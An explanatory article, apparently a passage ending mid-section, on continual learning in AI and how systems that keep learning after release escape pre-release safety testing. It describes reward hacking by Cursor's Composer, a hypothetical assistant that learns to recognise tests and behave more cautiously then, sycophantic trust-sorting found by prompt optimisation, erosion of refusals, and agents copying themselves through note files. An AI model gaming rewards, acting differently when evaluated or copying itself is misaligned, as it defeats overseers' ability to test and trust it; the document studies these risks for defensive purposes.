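# Continual learning in AI: whether safety methods also speed up capabilities, and how systems that change after release are tested and approved

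## What continual learning changes about a tested AI system

In continual learning, an AI system keeps learning from its own use after release, without being retrained from scratch. Developers want this because a system that stops learning at release goes out of date and repeats its mistakes, even when users correct them. But continual learning makes it harder to ensure that a system is safe, because test results describe the system as it was when tested and become less accurate as it keeps learning. This problem affects anyone who builds, tests or approves such a system, whether it is a chatbot, an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) or a medical device with adaptive software.

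Machine-learning research has an older and broader use of the term. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally from a stream of data that changes over time. What a network learns from the data should add to its earlier knowledge instead of overwriting it. Researchers in this tradition commonly run laboratory experiments that give a network a series of separate tasks. Much of the evidence on language models comes from such experiments on small models, not from products that learn from the public.

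### How a language model reaches its users

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Stephanie Chan's 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (slides updated February 2026) describes the standard order of training. Developers first train the network on text from across the internet (pre-training), sometimes add an intermediate stage, and then post-train it, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answer that earn a reward. During post-training, developers instil desirable behaviour, including refusing harmful requests.

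Then the developer stops changing the weights. Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), reduces the cycle to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The freezing is easy to overlook, but the value of the evaluation depends on it. Suppose that a government institute wants to know whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. It receives the model, has experts probe it and writes a report. The report is informative about the product because the model that ships is the model that the experts probed. Companies do bring out new versions, but each one is a separate event, and the company can test it before anyone uses it. (Barez adds that outsiders can see little of how often companies update their models.)

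### Four levels of learning after release

A system with fixed weights can still change with experience. A chatbot that applies a correction from earlier in the conversation has, in a small way, learned something. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts systems by where the effects of experience accumulate and how long they last.

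| Level | What past use can change | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A model that treats every query as its first |
| Learning within a session | The text of the current conversation | Until the session ends | A chatbot that adjusts to earlier messages |
| Learning through an external store | Notes or documents outside the model | Across sessions | Chatbot memory; agents that edit their own files |
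| Learning in the weights | The weights or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | Methods that retrain a model on its own use |

On this scale, an ordinary chatbot is not a frozen system, even though its weights are frozen. A product can combine several levels. Learning through a store or in the weights may happen separately for each user or centrally for all users. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-time fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) by a user and new versions from the developer, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience.

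They express the difference between the levels in one piece of notation. A system that receives a request x draws its output y from a probability distribution

p(y | z, x)

which reads as "the probability of output y, given the state z and the request x". The state z is everything the system carries with it at that moment: earlier messages, stored notes, the weights themselves. In a frozen system z keeps the value it had at release, here written z₀. The same request then always meets the same distribution, even if the individual answers vary by chance. At the other levels z changes with experience, through an update that depends on the input, the output and any feedback that comes back.

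Suppose a laboratory gives a system 1,000 harmful requests before release, and the system refuses 990. The laboratory has estimated the average chance of refusal for requests of that kind under p(y | z₀, x). Six months later, a customer's copy is in state z, and its refusal rate is an average over p(y | z, x). The 99 per cent figure still applies if z equals z₀, or if someone can show that the changes between z₀ and z did not affect refusals. A frozen system meets the first condition because its state stays at z₀. For an adaptive system, meaning one whose behaviour changes through use, someone has to provide evidence for the second.

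There will usually be many such copies. Two customers with different habits change their copies of the same product in different ways, and each copy's answers influence what its users ask next, which changes the copy further. Nobody can usefully inspect z directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile of what the system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities, such as how readily it refuses). The path of that profile over time is the system's trajectory. They want evaluators to study trajectories, using sandboxes that let a system learn under observation and monitors that forecast how its profile will change.

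Barez uses a narrower definition that counts only changes to the weights as continual learning. If a system retrieves a harmful document, its operator can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently when choosing a design, but the wider definition is better for testing because the output depends on z wherever z is stored. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that safety behaviour already weakens within single long conversations, and that some users exploit this to get past refusals. They claim only that similar failures are plausible for stores and weights, and the parallels they cite come largely from one-off training.

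### Forgetting, and why refusals are exposed to it

A neural network that has learned one task tends to lose it quickly and drastically when trained on another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because both tasks use the same weights. Training on the new task moves the weights towards values that suit that task, and nothing in the ordinary procedure holds them near the values that suited the old one. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that early researchers foresaw some loss but thought it might be mild. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic forgetting in simple networks after only a little training on new data.

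The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on a mixture of them, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity. Mixing is also the obvious remedy, but the storage and computing it needs grow with everything the network has ever learned, and companies often prefer to retrain from scratch at intervals. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) described a method that needs less of both, which slows learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Networks trained this way kept their skill through a series of handwritten-digit tasks and several Atari games, at a time when many researchers thought forgetting was inevitable. Protecting old weights often makes new tasks harder to learn, because the network has less freedom to change. This tension is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

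Continual learning can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. Post-training teaches a model to refuse by adjusting the same weights that later learning will adjust again, and Barez stresses that no partition separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured how fine-tuning affected refusals in two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on three harmless tasks in sequence, which were generating code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They also gave the models 240 harmful requests, and a separate model trained for the purpose judged which answers complied. In all six orders of the tasks, both models ended with a higher attack success rate (the share of harmful requests they complied with) than they started with, and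 much of the variation between orders was associated with which task came last. The result shows that refusals can erode without any hostile training data. Because the researchers chose the tasks and stopped after three, it does not provide an estimate of how fast refusals would erode in a product that learns from its users.

Some researchers think forgetting matters much less than it used to. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, notes that developers train large language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. New training interferes less with earlier learning in larger models and in those with extensive pre-training. He thinks scale and pre-training have substantially reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Chan also calls forgetting less of an issue than before.

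This is persuasive about skills but weaker about refusals, because developers do much of their safety training late in the sequence, with little training after it. The success of the whole sequence is therefore mostly evidence that early learning survives later training, and only weak evidence that refusals do. The order of training seems to matter. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite a two-task experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. They also cite an explanation from Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, where later training can easily undo it. Results from models with seven and eight billion weights cannot settle whether far larger models would retain their refusals better.

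### A coding assistant that drifts

Barez illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about a coding assistant called CodeBot. No one has observed the events he describes. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, writes secure code by default, and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, with suitable warnings. CodeBot passes and goes on sale. From then on, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Barez sketches three ways it might drift over six months.

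CodeBot's knowledge of exploits may grow because it learns from conversations with its users, including security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. The finding of "limited capability" would then no longer be accurate, even though nobody set out to teach CodeBot exploitation.

CodeBot's refusals may weaken even if nobody attacks it. Users sometimes object to a refusal by explaining that they test systems for a living, and many of them are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it becomes less likely to refuse.

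CodeBot may also learn to recognise tests. Formal wording and systematic probing are more common in evaluations than in ordinary work, and a system that responds to those cues could behave more cautiously during tests. Repeating the original tests would then make it look safer than it is in ordinary work.

Some of these stories require more assumptions than others. A system could gain knowledge from little more than exposure to the relevant conversations. Its refusals would weaken only if it learned from user satisfaction, a signal that a developer could avoid or correct. The idea that it would learn to recognize tests is the most speculative, and Barez introduces it with "perhaps".

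Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is the real system most like CodeBot. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of evaluations and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Composer is therefore a rapid series of checkpoints, or saved versions, that Cursor can test one at a time. The old logic of testing still applies to each checkpoint while it is in service.

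Even under this arrangement, Composer learned unwanted habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a software tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Neither habit involved harmful requests, and the second made the assistant more hesitant, whereas Barez fears that an assistant will become more compliant. But Composer's history supports his premise that a model learning from live use will find gaps in the learning signal that its designers overlooked.

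It is uncertain how close full continual learning is. In January 2026, Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable ones, and that he thought it was fairly far off by the standards of the field. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a Google Research method that gives a model a scheduled "sleep" phase, in which it moves what it picked up during use into its weights. The method is a research result and is not part of any product.

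### The last-mover advantage

Developers currently build up a model's abilities, then train it to behave well, then test it, and its weights do not change after that. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) call this the last-mover advantage of safety work. Continual learning removes this advantage because another round of learning follows the safety training and the tests. That round trains the system to succeed at whatever job it does for its users, on data that nobody has selected with safety in mind. They compare this to the way jobs change people, since someone whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about time.

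Continual learning weakens both testing and the filtering of training data. A system with months of accumulated memory is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because its memories form long chains of cause and effect that are difficult to imitate artificially. Developers filter dangerous material out of pre-training data so that the model never learns it, but a system that learns in use can acquire that material later. A malicious user could supply it piece by piece, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning. Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, warns that many safety methods assume frozen weights. He also describes a subtler failure, in which learning changes how a model classifies things, such as what counts as harm or deception. The model may then stop refusing a request it used to refuse reliably, because it now represents that request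 differently.

The loss is a matter of degree. Anyone can already retrain a model whose weights are public, so safety work was never guaranteed to be the last change made to those models. Subramani and colleagues think the risks are much smaller when people can read what the system has learned and when updates are bounded, meaning they cannot move the system more than a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems with unbounded and unreadable updates, though competition could change that. They also see a possible benefit, because a developer who notices bad behaviour in a new situation could correct it quickly through the same process by which the system learns everything else.

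Chan explains that current methods do not let developers repeat safety work after every update. One example is the model card, the document in which a developer reports how a model performed on fixed benchmarks and under red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). The results describe a static model, and the tests cost too much to run continually. Another is reinforcement learning in post-training, which is too large and expensive to repeat for each change. She asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new model states a day.

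Even if tests were cheaper, a system that learns from what it encounters may adapt to an evaluation that is run repeatedly, because the evaluation becomes part of its learning signal. Chan sees some promise in classifiers that screen behaviour during use, and in consistency tests, which check that a relation holds even when the right answer has changed. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws equally by day and by night, whatever the laws currently are. When she gave the talk, nobody had applied these techniques to continual learning, and she doubted that they would be enough.

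A developer can also try to make the learning itself safer, so that a system keeps its refusals as its weights change. But a technique that keeps a network from forgetting its refusals may equally keep it from forgetting its skills. Because forgetting is the main technical obstacle to continual learning, safer learning methods could also speed up capabilities. It is also far from obvious how to test a system whose later behaviour depends on experiences it has not yet had. Regulators approve a product for an intended use, the purpose its maker states, but a system that learns can acquire uses its maker never stated. It is unclear what an approval tied to a fixed purpose still means for such a system.

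## Choosing where the system stores what it learns

A developer who wants a system to keep learning after release must first decide where the system will store what it learns. The system can write notes in ordinary language and read them later while its weights stay fixed, which is called text memory. It can instead adjust its weights, or combine the two methods. The choice affects how easily people can find and undo a bad lesson.

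### How an agent learns through notes

When a customer-service agent closes a complaint about a late parcel, the software around its language model can prompt the model to write a short note on what happened and what worked. AgentWiki's *Continual Learning Agents* gives code for one system that stores such notes. The model adds keywords and tags to the note. The system then converts the note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and uses it to find the ten most similar notes in the store. The model rates their relevance, and the system links the new note to those that score above 0.7. Finally, the model revises the related older notes in light of the new one.

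When another complaint about a parcel arrives, the system searches the store and copies the best matches into the context window, which is the text the model processes while it answers. The model reads the notes together with the customer's message and replies, without any change to its weights. If the search misses a note, the agent behaves as if it had never written the note.

Simpler designs skip the search. For example, the coding agent Claude Code reads standing notes from a text file called CLAUDE.md, which users can open and edit.

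### Turning rewards into a written instruction

Notes record experience, but a system also needs a way to work out which behaviour to repeat. Reinforcement learning does this by adjusting the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, instead use the same rewards to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message.

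They apply GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser that uses two language models, an executor and an optimiser. The executor answers many training examples under the current prompt, and a reward function scores its answers. The optimiser model receives the examples, answers and scores, and proposes a better prompt. The cycle repeats, and GEPA keeps the prompts that score best.

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether people could see a bad lesson in the resulting text, using three settings with reward functions that a model could exploit. In one, simulated users described mistaken or far-fetched beliefs. The reward function favoured agreeing with users who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past and correcting users who had checked it. The optimised prompt explicitly instructed the model to search the user's history, then debunk the suspicions of users who were sceptical of AI advice and confirm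 those of users who trusted it. Models that learned from the same rewards through their weights very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were sorting users by trust. The other settings were a quiz with misleading hints and a word game in which the model assessed its own work. In all three settings, most of the prompts that produced frequent cheating also described it, and they did so more consistently than the reasoning of models trained through their weights.

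The researchers could then have a language model delete the exploitative instructions and keep the useful ones. Cheating generally fell, and the model did better at what the researchers wanted. But some cheating remained. For instance, a leftover instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model endorse delusions again. An optimised prompt may also not mention cheating that the model would do unprompted.

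In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, although showing the optimiser examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. Some strategies may be hard to put into words. But the rewards in these settings were deliberately flawed, so a lower reward partly reflects less cheating, and the gap in useful performance could be smaller or larger than the gap in reward.

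### Learning in the weights

A weight update can start from the same record of what the system did and how it turned out, but it ends in numbers. A training program measures the error in the model's output, works out how each weight contributed to it, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights before the step, θ′ is the weights after it, L(θ) is the error, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the step size. Training takes a very large number of these steps.

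*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes current language models as working at only two speeds. The attention layers, which relate each word to the rest of the conversation, respond to every new token. The feedforward layers, which hold long-term knowledge, do not change once training ends. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

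Their remedy is to add intermediate speeds through a "continuum memory system," in which different blocks of weights update at different intervals. Suppose one block updates every hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand. The fast block can adapt to a new subject within a conversation, but later material soon overwrites what it learned. The slow block keeps what it learns for longer. When the fast block forgets something, the slow block may still hold part of it, so the model can partly recover the loss.

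Behrouz and colleagues combined this memory with a component that learns its own update rule to build a model called Hope. They report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language, answering questions about unfamiliar documents and reasoning over long texts. These tasks measure ability, so they provide no evidence about whether refusals survive the updates. Behrouz and colleagues also advocate systems with no separate phases for training and use, which would remove the usual time for safety testing, between the two.

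### What products use in late 2026

Persistent memory in products is mostly text. ChatGPT can recall a user's name from an earlier chat by looking up information and placing it in context, as Fazl Barez points out in his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Claude Code keeps files of notes, and the code editor Cursor lets users save standing rules. Most research on adapting agents similarly extends the context window or builds stores of past interactions, and it typically assumes a frozen model, according to *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026).

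As of early October 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights are continuously updated from public use. The closest product is Cursor's Composer, but it is a specialised coding model, and Cursor releases it as a series of tested versions.

The main obstacle to updating weights during use is technical. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that defends text memory as the default path, notes that such attempts usually end in catastrophic forgetting, or permit only tiny changes because each user supplies so little useful data. But in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche argues that recent research may have brought learning in the weights closer than people commonly assume. A developer choosing a design now should therefore expect the options to change.

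### Correcting and undoing a bad lesson

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service agent that learns to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for one. If the agent stored this lesson in its notes, a supervisor can search them for "refund" and correct or delete the relevant note. The change takes effect the next time the agent consults its notes.

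If the habit is stored in the agent's weights, the supervisor sees only that refunds are rising. One option is to restore a checkpoint from before the habit began, but this works only if someone kept one and knows when the habit started. It also discards everything useful the agent has learned since. Another option is to train the agent out of the habit, but that changes the weights again, and someone then has to test what else has changed.

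Deleting a note doesn't always remove its influence, though. In the system AgentWiki describes, the system revises older notes when it adds new ones, so the refund lesson could remain in older notes that didn't record a refund. To undo a lesson completely, an operator needs dated copies of the whole store, much as a developer needs checkpoints of the weights.

Agents also have to compress their notes, because an unlimited store would be unusable. *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* argues that each round of compression can change how an agent handles requests it previously handled well. The paper calls this interference and defines it as the expected difference between the agent's behaviour before and after an update. Interference depends on how often the agent later retrieves the part of memory that the update changed. If the refund notes are in a separate module that the agent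 never consults about passwords, compressing them should not change its answers about passwords.

Notes can also become hard to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training agents with reinforcement learning to write and use memories, with a penalty for length so that the memories still fit in the context window, but acknowledges that this might push agents towards very dense notes that people struggle to understand.

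It is therefore not enough to ask whether a system uses text. Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, suggest four questions about a memory design:

- **Storage:** Does the system keep memories in natural language, or as lists of numbers that only the model can use?
- **Retrieval:** Can people tell how the system finds a memory, or does it rely on a search that is hard to interpret?
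- **Detachment:** Can an operator separate the memories from the main model?
- **Use:** Does the model reason in words about a memory it has retrieved, or can the memory affect the answer without any mention?

The customer-service agent's notes do well on storage and detachment. They do less well on retrieval, because the agent finds them by comparing embeddings, and a reader can't tell from the notes alone how the model uses them. Lessons spread through a model's main weights fail on both storage and detachment.

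Mixed designs try to keep some of the advantages of both. Subramani and colleagues would like to see systems that put the most safety-critical lessons into a written prompt and use weight updates for performance that prompts cannot achieve. A reader commenting on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* suggests that people first clean up an optimised prompt and a developer then trains the model to behave as if it had that prompt. The model would not have to process a long prompt with every request, and people would still have a readable record of the intended lesson. The developer would still have to check that the model had learned that lesson and nothing else.

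### Bounded and unbounded updates

A developer can also limit how far learning may take the system from the tested version, wherever it stores what it learns. Without a limit, updates can take it arbitrarily far. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats the difference between bounded and unbounded updates as one of degree, since a bound can be tight or loose.

A bound needs a measure of distance. One natural measure compares the probabilities of the system's outputs now, p(y | z, x), with those at release, p(y | z₀, x), over a sample of requests x:

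average over x of KL( p(· | z, x) ‖ p(· | z₀, x) ) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, and ε is the limit the developer sets.

A bound on divergence helps protect refusals only if the sample used to measure it contains plenty of requests that the system ought to refuse. Suppose that a system refused 99 per cent of harmful requests at release and now refuses 90 per cent. The divergence on those requests, counting only whether the system refuses, is about 0.14. If one request in a thousand in the sample is harmful and behaviour on the rest has not changed, the average is only about 0.00014. Compliance with harmful requests has risen tenfold, but a developer who measured divergence on ordinary traffic would hardly notice.

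The developer must also measure changes against the tested version rather than the latest one. Twenty updates that each lower the refusal rate by half a percentage point would together take it from 99 to 89 per cent, though each drop would look small.

When a system learns by updating its weights, developers can keep it closer to its starting point by penalising changes to the weights or by replaying older training examples. Text memory leaves the weights unchanged, but one short instruction stored there can still change an agent's behaviour considerably. With text memory, though, the operator can return to the tested version at any time by running the model without its notes.

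### Would developers keep using readable memory?

Subramani and colleagues think that whichever form of memory developers adopt first may be hard to replace. If text memory comes first, developers will build software that depends on text, find ways for agents to share notes, and read those notes to work out why an agent failed. A company that switched to learning in the weights would lose much of this, so it would switch only for a large gain in performance. The researchers see a precedent in chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Companies now get enough business and safety value from reading it that a less readable method would have to perform much better to replace it.

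This is a good reason for safety-minded developers to prefer text memory early on, leaving aside whether promoting it would also speed up AI. But the argument depends on text memory being good enough for tasks that last months. If it isn't, companies will have a strong incentive to switch despite the cost.

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that notes cannot support open-ended learning. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about a subject that later learning can build on. The game-playing program AlphaZero built its skill by playing many games against itself, and its weights changed throughout. Byrnes also doubts that any system of notes could substitute for the twenty years in which a fifteen-year-old grows into a world expert. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* similarly describes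 learning as what happens when a model updates its weights.

In the discussion below his post, Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contained nothing related to linear algebra, but which has several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further. The concepts build on one another, so understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first. But the model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and its weights do not change between passes, so it has to make sense of the textbooks from scratch every time. Byrnes thinks that notes the model writes to itself would not help, because they amount to more pages of textbook. A human student can understand her notes later because her brain changes as she studies.

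One commenter replied that writing does get around the limit on the number of layers. A model could work out one concept, write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, and start from that when working out the next concept. Reinforcement learning could make it better at this. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at such learning and conceded that the process might be extremely inefficient. Another commenter pointed to a method Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network quickly generates a small set of additional weights from new material. Byrnes did not think this counted as open-ended learning either.

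According to Byrnes, nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, so his prediction is untested. Even if he is right, many products do not need what he describes. A customer-service agent, for example, has to remember policies, customers and procedures, all of which it can express in concepts the model already has. The central claim of *Prosaic Continual Learning* is that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that context and memory cannot produce a new field of mathematics.

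The path-dependence argument is therefore more convincing for everyday products than for research. If Byrnes is right, notes won't be enough when an agent has to develop new ideas over a long period, which AI companies would particularly like agents to do in AI research. A company might then keep text memory in its public products and internally use systems that learn by updating their weights. The commenter who defended notes thought that even automated AI research might not need learning of that depth, because models already know the relevant fields well and many easy improvements remain.

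### Readable memory can still be unsafe

One risk of readable memory is that it makes an agent easier to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that if everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent could reproduce itself without stealing any weights, by copying those files and starting a new agent that reads them.

A more immediate risk is that useful experience makes an agent less careful. Shao and colleagues tested this in agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). The table shows their main results and the effects of the simple remedies they tried.

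| What changed | Measure | Before or without the change | Afterwards | With a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a 7-billion-weight model) | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: coding strategies | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: past cases and ratings | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools the agent made | Unsafe outcomes | No comparison | 65.5% | Not tested |
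| Tools from outside | Refusals of malicious code (best model) | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

To study learning stored in weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they generated for themselves. Safety declined in every model. In two seven-billion-weight models tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training, it declined gradually. The decline occurred even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, which agrees with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's findings on harmless fine-tuning tasks. A separate agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. Extra safety training recovered only part of the loss.

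The workflow experiment began with an agent that answered coding questions in one step. An optimiser then tried to improve its coding performance over twenty rounds. The best workflow generated three answers independently and combined them. When a request was harmful, the combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which could also be the more dangerous one. The attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. Because the agent already complied with most harmful requests before the optimisation, the experiment shows that a workflow can make a weak safeguard worse, but it gives less evidence about strong safeguards.

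The results for tools are harder to attribute to learning. In 25 test cases, an agent did a harmless task during which it could create a tool, and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. The main results include no comparison with agents that did the second task without an earlier tool, so some of these failures may be ordinary insecure programming. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in eight popular software projects to create 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28 per cent of the samples. When told to assess safety first, the same model refused 69 per cent, so much of the initial failure came from the lack of that instruction.

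The memory experiments are the most relevant to the choice between notes and weights, since the models' weights never changed. In the first, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarised the strategies it found useful. With those strategies in its context, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. Its attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, which was less than refusals fell, because many of the answers it now gave did not succeed in doing harm. The strategies came from fixing software, so a supervisor who checked them for dangerous content might well have found nothing to delete. The way to discover the problem was to test the agent with its notes in place.

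For the second memory experiment, the researchers wrote histories of past cases for 40 situations in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. The histories linked certain actions to good feedback. In one medical case, an agent whose memory linked reassurance to good feedback suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. None of the models acted unsafely without memory, but with it the unsafe rate averaged 71.8 per cent. This average does not estimate how often agents in real products would go wrong, because the researchers designed the histories to contain a misleading pattern. However, the experiment shows that capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, will follow such a pattern in their notes. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the unsafe rate, but the rate remained above half.

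All these figures come from one research group and from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current systems. The group also ran one simulation in which a service agent built up its own memory over 100 interactions and answered ten test queries after every ten interactions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. The exact timing means little with so few queries and a single simulated service, but the decline was much more abrupt than the one that followed updates to the weights.

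## Keeping safety behaviour while the weights are updated

A developer cannot read what a system has learned in its weights, so each update has to leave the safety training intact. Most researchers who work on this treat safety training as the first task in a sequence and later learning as the tasks that follow, so they can borrow methods invented to stop networks forgetting skills. *Safety-Oriented Stability Biases for Continual Learning* (Gaurav, 2020) had already applied this idea to classifiers that a company validates for safety before release, where later learning should not erase the knowledge that passed validation. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that researchers have paid more attention to how well these methods keep skills than to how well they keep safety behaviour.

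### Why safety training is easy to overwrite

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B on nine pairs of tasks, in both orders. Each pair combined a safety task, such as recognising toxic statements or answering questions without relying on stereotypes, with a skill task, such as answering school science questions. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task. In one pair, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell from 98 to 55 per cent after the model was trained on the science questions. In the reverse order, accuracy on the science questions fell by only one percentage point.

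Their explanation uses the shape of the error around the trained weights. Suppose that safety training ends at weights θ\*, near a minimum of the safety error L_safe, and that later learning moves the weights by Δθ. The safety error then rises by about

L_safe(θ\* + Δθ) − L_safe(θ\*) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

Here H is a matrix that describes how sharply the error curves in each direction, ρ is the largest of those curvatures, ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the move. The minimum was markedly sharper for two of the three safety tasks than for the skills, so a move of the same length could do more damage. A developer can therefore protect safety training by keeping the move short or by steering it in directions where the safety error is nearly flat.

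### Replaying old examples

Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps a small store of harmful requests from the safety training. For each request x, it also stores s, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to the possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Later training then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + α × average over (x, s) in B of ‖f_θ(x) − s‖²

where L_new(θ) is the error on the new material, B is the store, f_θ(x) is the current model's scores for the stored request, and α sets how much the old scores count.

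Suppose the safety-trained model gave a score of 6 to a word that opens a refusal and 2 to a word that opens a compliant answer. If only those two words are counted, it refuses 98 per cent of the time. Later training shifts the scores to 5 and 3. The model still refuses 88 per cent of the time, but the squared difference between the old and new scores is already 1 + 1 = 2, and DER pushes the scores back towards 6 and 2. Simpler forms of replay store only the text of the refusal, not how strongly the model preferred it.

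Refresh Learning also replays stored examples, but adds a small step before each training step, meant to clear unimportant information from the weights. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples. Instead, it keeps a copy of the safety-trained model, runs both models on the new material, and penalises differences between their last internal layers. This suits a company that cannot keep old data, but the new material may contain no harmful requests to compare the two models on.

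### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested on handwritten digits and Atari games, works on the weights instead of the answers:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

In this formula, θᵢ is the current value of weight number i, θ\*ᵢ is its value after safety training, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, λ is the overall strength of the penalty, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all the weights. To estimate Fᵢ, the developer runs the safety-trained model on N examples from the safety training:

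Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (∂ log p(yₙ | xₙ; θ\*) / ∂θᵢ)²

The term in brackets measures how much a small change in weight i would alter the log-probability of output yₙ for request xₙ. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1, moving the first adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving the second by the same amount.

EWC roughly approximates the curvature formula by using Fᵢ for the curvature along each weight. It treats each weight separately, so it misses damage that occurs only when several weights change together. As with any bound on updates, θ\* has to stay at the version that evaluators tested.

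### Removing part of an update

Gradient projection changes the update itself. Let g be the gradient of the new-task error, so that ordinary training with step size η moves the weights by −ηg. Let U be a matrix whose columns are the directions to protect, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The developer replaces g with

g′ = g − U Uᵀ g

The product Uᵀg measures how much of g lies along each protected direction. Multiplying by U turns those amounts back into a change in the weights, which the formula subtracts.

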